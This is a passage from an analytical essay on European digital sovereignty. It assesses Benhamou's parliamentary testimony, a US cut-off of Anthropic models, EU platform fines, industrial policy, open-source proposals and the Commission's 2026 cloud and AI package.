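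It also cites the Dutch government's refusal to let Kyndryl, an American technology services company, buy Solvinity, a Dutch firm that hosts systems behind the Netherlands' digital identity service. According to CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*, this was the first time the Dutch investment-screening office had blocked an American purchase. A central worry was that American ownership would make Dutch identity data subject to the CLOUD Act. The minister responsible, Willemijn Aerdts, still praised the value of American technology companies to the Dutch economy.

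The Dutch vetoed foreign control of Solvinity before it existed, so nobody had the chance to use it. The veto fits Benhamou's diagnosis better than his remedy, because Solvinity is not a giant and the Netherlands protected it with an ordinary screening law. But the government could keep the service under Dutch control only because a capable Dutch company already ran it. France did not have that option with the Health Data Hub, which had an American supplier from the start.

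### What the order confirmed

Benhamou deserves some credit for his April warning. The order showed that the American government can cut every European user off from an AI service within hours, by letter and without a new law. The French AI and Digital Council concluded that the kill switch had "materialised". Mathilde Velliet of Ifri told Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*, that the decision made real a risk that was on everyone's mind outside the United States.

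But Benhamou had warned more specifically that the threat of selective cut-offs deters European governments from enforcing their laws. In June the US government demanded nothing from Europe. It gave a security reason, cut off its own citizens as well, and did not restrict Anthropic's other models. Access became selective later, when approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back and Europeans did not. Even then, the government was restoring access to a dangerous tool in stages rather than punishing Europe, though a government that can choose who gets access can also use that power to reward and punish. These events don't show whether fear of a cut-off has ever stopped the EU from imposing a fine.

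The documented harm to Europeans is small. Four days into the shutdown, franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle : cinq questions sur le blocage des dernières IA d'Anthropic* (2026) described the consequences as limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it, and they could return to the tools they had used the week before. Bergen and Nussbaum noted that banks, law firms and government offices were rushing to adopt the software. If a similar order came a year after such a rush, it would do far more damage. For now, the case of the court officials remains better evidence of harm, because they lost services they relied on in daily life.

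European models could have filled the gap for some tasks but not others. Mistral's models were a usable substitute for drafting, translation and much routine programming, as were the older American models that stayed online. But Europe had no model comparable to Mythos 5 for finding unknown flaws in software. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 outperformed every other model and all but the most skilled human experts at that work. The French AI and Digital Council called the dependence a first-order vulnerability for this reason. It also wrote that developers in France have very limited opportunities to work at the frontier of AI, apart from a few exceptions such as Mistral and AMI Labs. A leading European AI company would have helped in June only if its models had been nearly as good as Anthropic's.

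### The American interest in selling

Cut-offs also cost the United States money. American cloud providers take in more than 40 billion euros a year from European customers, according to Synergy, and every threat gives those customers a reason to leave. Lescure made this point when he said the order might backfire on Washington. In late 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The Next Web noted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that freezing Anthropic's flagship model meant sending paying customers elsewhere, but said it was unclear how much competitive pressure influenced the reversal.

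The French AI and Digital Council considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting unlikely. That seems right, probably mainly because American companies have a commercial interest in keeping their European customers. This interest protects access to frontier AI less well, since officials can cite a security danger, and the June order went ahead despite the cost to Anthropic. It hardly protects individuals, because losing one judge as a customer costs an American company almost nothing. Microsoft promised in 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That may reassure a ministry, but it does little for someone on a sanctions list, whom American companies may not serve without a licence.

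## Industrial policy and European champions

Benhamou wants Europe to respond to foreign control by building up its own suppliers, with the state as customer and investor. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026 that a finance ministry director had once dismissed industrial policy as a twentieth-century term. He answered that every successful country practises it, including the United States, China and South Korea.

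### What Benhamou proposes

Benhamou proposes a Buy European Act, under which public bodies would favour European suppliers, and a European version of the US Small Business Act of 1953, which would give small firms priority for a share of public contracts. He says the second measure would cost almost nothing, which is plausible because the state would be buying anyway. He also wants the 27 member states to borrow jointly to fund larger investments in technology.

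Benhamou also wants more mergers. He thinks Brussels has judged them too narrowly by their effect on prices and should also consider the innovation that Europe loses. Yet he complains that regulators let Facebook create a monopoly over the data of billions of people by buying WhatsApp and Instagram. That complaint supports stricter merger control. The two positions are consistent only if the rules treat European companies more leniently than American ones.

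Benhamou wants to concentrate funding on a few sectors. He mocked an earlier French plan to support 34 industries, saying a government that chooses 34 has chosen none. His own list still covers a large part of the economy: health, energy, sustainable technology, finance and transport, plus AI, robotics and encryption. His strongest arguments are for health, where Europe's public insurance systems give it a reason to build services that American companies would not, and for sustainable technology, where the United States has cut research funding.

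Separation is the harshest measure Benhamou discusses short of a ban. At the hearing he called for TikTok to be separated financially and technically from its Chinese owner. In AI, separation could stop Microsoft or Google from tying their own AI services to the software and search products that already reach most Europeans. Umberto Berkani, who heads investigations at the French competition authority, told the inquiry that existing law allows break-ups but requires an extremely high standard of proof.

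### The purchasing figures

Benhamou said that one euro of public purchasing is worth seven euros of subsidy to a company. He gave no source, and the ratio is doubtful as a general rule. A company can keep all of a subsidy, but it has to spend most of a contract's value on doing the work. A contract may still be worth more in the long run, because it gives a young company a customer it can point to and income that lenders can count on. That is a good reason to prefer contracts, but the benefit must vary widely between companies.

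Benhamou also said that 27 percent of US federal contracts go to small firms, and he asked the deputies to check the figure. It is about right, as the actual share was about 28 percent in 2023. The legal target is at least 23 percent, according to the inquiry's final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026). American officials generally reserve a contract for small firms when they expect at least two of them to bid at a fair price. But a "small" American manufacturer can have as many as 1,500 employees, while the European limit is 250, so the same percentage would be harder to meet in Europe.

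French start-ups sold 2.3 billion euros' worth of goods and services to public bodies in 2023. That was a third more than the year before, but only 1.4 percent of what those bodies bought. Start-ups wait 32 weeks on average between first contacting an administration and signing a contract, and 46 weeks for the first payment. For a company short of cash, faster payment might help as much as a quota.

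A Buy European Act also faces a legal obstacle that Benhamou did not mention. A World Trade Organization agreement on public purchasing requires European public bodies to treat American bidders as they treat European ones in most contracts. China and India have not signed it, so Europe can already exclude their companies. The United States negotiated an exception for its small-business contracts, but the EU has no such exception. To copy the American system in full, Europe would have to renegotiate the agreement or rely on its exceptions for security and public order.

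### What the 800 billion euros covers

Benhamou described the Draghi report's main recommendation as 800 billion euros a year for ten years, and the Draghi plan as joint borrowing to invest in technology. Draghi estimated that 750 to 800 billion euros of additional investment was needed each year between 2025 and 2030. About 450 billion was for the energy transition, including transport, and 50 billion for defence. About 150 billion, a fifth of the total, was for digital technology, and most of the rest was for research and innovation.

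Nor did Draghi expect governments to provide most of the money. He noted that private investors have historically made about four-fifths of productive investment in Europe. If digital investment followed the same pattern, the public part would be roughly 30 billion euros a year. Benhamou is right that Draghi recommended joint borrowing for shared projects. But by comparing the 800 billion with the EU's 750-billion-euro post-Covid recovery plan, which was funded entirely by public borrowing, Benhamou made the new debt look far larger than Draghi's figures imply. The smaller sum would be easier to defend in Germany, whose chancellor, as Benhamou acknowledged, opposes new joint debt.

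### Fines and their effects

Benhamou is right that the EU has never come close to the maximum penalties under its platform laws. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10 percent, or 20 percent for repeat offences. By the time he spoke, the European Commission had imposed three fines under these laws, on Apple, Meta and X. Apple's fine of 500 million euros was less than 0.2 percent of its annual turnover.

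The Commission has imposed much larger fines under ordinary competition law. These are its main decisions against the large American platforms since 2010:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine (million euros) | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Microsoft | Competition law | 561 | Failing to offer Windows users a choice of browser, as it had promised |
| June 2017 | Google | Competition law | 2,420 | Favouring its own shopping service in search results |
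| July 2018 | Google | Competition law | 4,125, after a court reduced it | Making phone manufacturers install its search engine and browser |
| March 2019 | Google | Competition law | 1,490, before a court annulled it in 2024 | Exclusivity clauses in search advertising |
| March 2024 | Apple | Competition law | 1,840 | Stopping music apps from telling users about cheaper offers |
| November 2024 | Meta | Competition law | 798 | Tying its classified ads service to Facebook |
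| April 2025 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | 500 | Stopping developers from directing users to offers outside its App Store |
| April 2025 | Meta | Digital Markets Act | 200 | Making users either pay or accept targeted advertising |
| September 2025 | Google | Competition law | 2,950 | Favouring its own advertising exchange |
| December 2025 | X | Digital Services Act | 120 | Misleading verification badges and too little openness about advertising and data |

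Chatelain gives a total of 17.2 billion euros, which includes French fines on Apple and Google but not the fine on X. This is too high because it includes the Google fine that the court annulled. It also counts a French fine on Apple at its original 1.1 billion euros, although a Paris court cut it to about 372 million. Correcting for both brings the total to about 15 billion euros.

The fines have not stopped the conduct. Google accounts for 70 percent of the total and received another large fine in 2025. Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind much of the legislation, told the inquiry that 120 million euros was a derisory amount for companies of this size.

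Rules that require a company to change a particular practice have done more. In April 2026 the Commission reported that several smaller browsers and search engines had gained users since the Digital Markets Act forced the large platforms to offer a choice. Apple now has to allow rival app stores on its phones, and a small company has connected its messaging service to WhatsApp. The Commission was assessing its own law, and none of this threatens Google or Apple. But the changes didn't depend on a European giant, and some of the companies that benefited, such as the search engines Qwant and Ecosia, are European. Regulation can help a European industry grow, whereas Benhamou mostly argues that the industry has to come first.

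The cloud market is better evidence for Benhamou's view. In early 2024, Google and Amazon stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data out, before a new EU law required it. European providers' market share has hardly changed since. Leaving became cheaper, but customers still had to rebuild their systems on another provider's platform.

Brazil provides the clearest test of Benhamou's claim that regulation fails without domestic companies. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge blocked X across the country after it refused to suspend accounts and closed its local office. X gave in within six weeks and paid its fines. Brazil had no social media giant of its own, and many users moved to Bluesky or LinkedIn, which are also American. The United States later imposed a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, partly on the grounds that Brazil was restricting free speech, so Benhamou is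 right to expect retaliation. But a government can block a social network much more easily than the software its hospitals run on. The case therefore contradicts his general claim, but not a narrower one about services that customers cannot quickly replace.

The French competition authority told the inquiry that the Commission had come under regular pressure to go easier on American companies, including in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. Breton said he learned he was unwelcome in the United States a few days after the fine on X, though he did not claim that the fine was the reason. American pressure may have kept other fines small, but it did not stop the Commission from fining Google almost three billion euros in September 2025.

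### Chatelain's objection

Cyrielle Chatelain mainly questioned how a European giant would make money. To compete with Google or Microsoft, it would need enormous investment, and investors would expect a return. She said the inquiry's witnesses had all traced the American companies' returns to locking customers in, raising prices and exploiting data, so a European company that raised as much money would end up doing the same. She also pointed out that Kate Crawford, a researcher whom Benhamou had quoted on the political importance of AI, condemns this kind of monopoly.

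She asked him how large a champion needed to be and how Europe could keep it from becoming a monopolist. He gave no size and assured her only that Europe could contain a company with no hostile government behind it. This answers the danger of a foreign cut-off well. A company with its headquarters, managers and main assets in Europe can't easily ignore a European court, and Washington would have little reason to retaliate on its behalf.

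Building European champions is a poor answer to the danger of monopoly, because a company's home government can also shield it from regulators. Benhamou criticises Ireland for protecting the American companies it hosts, but Ireland does so because they bring jobs and tax revenue. A champion's home country would have the same motive, and more national pride at stake. In 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen, a European champion, for cheating on diesel emissions, which Germany had not stopped despite having full authority over the company.

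Total, Chatelain's own example, illustrates the same problem. Total is subject to French law, and parliament could cap its fuel prices in France or tax its profits there more heavily. The example therefore shows more about governments' reluctance to confront a company they regard as a national asset than about the state's powers.

Size can also leave a European company more exposed to American pressure. When the United States sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court, some European banks and insurers also stopped serving them, fearing legal trouble in the American market. A company that competes worldwide almost certainly does business in the United States and so has something to lose there. A smaller company that sells only in Europe may be freer to ignore American pressure. Benhamou doesn't account for this in his reply, though it affects the companies he wants to create.

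### The economists' case

Many economists oppose picking champions even where the monopoly problem is manageable. Officials rarely know which company or technology will succeed. A company that expects the state to rescue it has less reason to improve, and a government that has put its reputation behind a project struggles to cancel it. Meanwhile, customers pay more or put up with a worse product.

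France has already tried to create national champions in cloud computing. In 2012 the state committed 150 million euros to two "sovereign" providers, Cloudwatt and Numergy, led by large French companies. Neither found enough customers, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020. OVH, which the government had left out, became the country's leading home-grown cloud company. Airbus, the usual counterexample, succeeded after decades of state support, but in an industry with few competitors, where a new aircraft sells for decades. An AI model can be out of date within months, so officials have much less time to correct a bad choice.

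Some economists do favour industrial policy. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies to Chinese manufacturers raised productivity more when governments spread them among competing firms. This supports Benhamou's proposal to give small companies more contracts but counts against his proposal to merge them.

Berkani also denied that competition law prevents champions from emerging. Authorities look at a merger's effects in the market where the companies compete. If national rules confine that market to France or Germany, a merger can create a company that is dominant there but small by world standards. Removing those rules would make such mergers easier to approve and help companies grow without merging. Mistral's Arthur Mensch described having to set up companies in about ten European countries, each with its own employment law and rules on stock options. Benhamou spoke at the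 hearing about unifying Europe's capital markets but not about these barriers, which may hold companies back more than merger control does.

### Open source instead of giants

Nicolas Bonnet, the Green deputy, questioned whether Europe should imitate the American model. He said a European giant would not solve everything, because authorities can't always tell what a company's code does and so struggle to enforce the law. He preferred open software, which anyone can inspect and modify, and thought Europe could offer it to the rest of the world as an alternative to the big powers' products.

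Benhamou saw no conflict between this and his own position. He said that open source was an industry too, and that Google had built Android on it. Android shows that a profitable business can be built on free software, but it also supports Bonnet's worry, because it helped make Google dominant. If a supplier withdraws, another company can take over maintenance of open code, so customers don't lose the software. But open code doesn't stop one company from controlling the services that most people use with it.

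Bonnet has a strong case for office software and databases. Chatelain estimates that French public bodies spend 1.5 billion euros a year on software from outside Europe, and that they could replace about a billion euros' worth of it with open-source products now. The national gendarmerie has already switched, but it has a large technical staff, while some ministries have outsourced most of theirs. The savings would be smaller than a billion euros, because public bodies would still have to pay people to install and maintain the software.

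The case is weaker for AI, because training and running even an open model requires expensive chips. Europe could use open models from China or the United States without their makers' permission, but it would depend on those makers for the next version.

### The inquiry's proposals

In her report, which the inquiry approved in July 2026, Chatelain agrees with Benhamou about the Buy European Act but disagrees with him about giant companies. Her model is many companies working with shared, open software, so that none can dictate terms to the others. She quotes Henri Verdier, a former French digital ambassador, as saying that "it is not enough to change the nationality of the tyrant" (translated). The report's 29 proposals do not bind the government.

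Her boldest proposal is to require open source in software contracts for the state and public companies from 2030, whereas Benhamou treats open source as one tool among several. She would also require digital companies to repay start-up aid and research tax credits if they sold themselves to a non-European buyer.

She does accept that France already has companies it must not lose. She proposes golden shares in Mistral and in ChapsVision, which is replacing Palantir at the domestic intelligence service. These shares would let the state veto the sale of strategic assets and approve large changes in ownership, however small its stake. Parliament would first have to change the law, which covers only companies that existed before 2018. The public investment bank would also have to raise its stake in Mistral from 2 to 5 percent. Golden shares address Benhamou's fear of relocation more directly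 than anything he proposed at the hearing, but they would not stop a company from overcharging its customers.

Some of her proposals conflict. She wants to ban proprietary AI from public administrations and to enforce a strict definition of open-source AI, which requires developers to give detailed information about their training data. The Open Source Initiative, which wrote the definition, has said that Mistral's Mixtral model does not meet it. Yet the government plans to give a million civil servants an assistant based on Mistral's models. If her rules applied as written, France could be protecting Mistral with a golden share while banning officials from using many of its products.

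### The Commission's package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented its technological sovereignty package. It includes two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

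Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists sums large enough to please Benhamou: 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, and 100 billion for cloud computing and AI. But most of these are targets for investment that the Commission hopes to attract, so they don't replace the joint borrowing he wants. Open source gets only two billion over seven years, which suggests that the Commission is closer to Benhamou than to Bonnet on where the money should go.

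The cloud law would create a common purchasing framework for public bodies and require member states to assess the risks of depending on foreign suppliers, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years by speeding up permits. Chatelain, by contrast, wants a moratorium on data centres that foreign companies or property investors develop, or that will not serve European users. Both positions have merit, since Europe is short of capacity, but American companies account for more than half of the French projects under development, excluding those of property developers and investment funds.

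The Commission has shown that it can favour European suppliers without a new law. In April 2026 it scored bids for its own cloud contract on sovereignty, and chose four European providers or consortia. One group included OVHcloud and another included Mistral, so companies can evidently bid together without merging. But the contract is worth at most 180 million euros over six years, a tiny part of the European cloud market.

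The cloud law is not in force. The Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it, and in mid-November 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still described it as a proposal. The Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. In November, members of the Parliament said the law should give Europe more control over essential technology and help its companies compete worldwide, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Opponents, most of them from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

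Other critics think the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is too weak. Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) concluded in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the purchasing rules would probably preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission talks about sovereignty but has written rules for managing information security. Its legal test, whether a service helps to preserve "public order", also limits which public-sector activities the rules cover. If they are right, most public bodies could keep buying from the hyperscalers much as they do now, and European suppliers would not gain the large, dependable customer that Benhamou's policy relies on.
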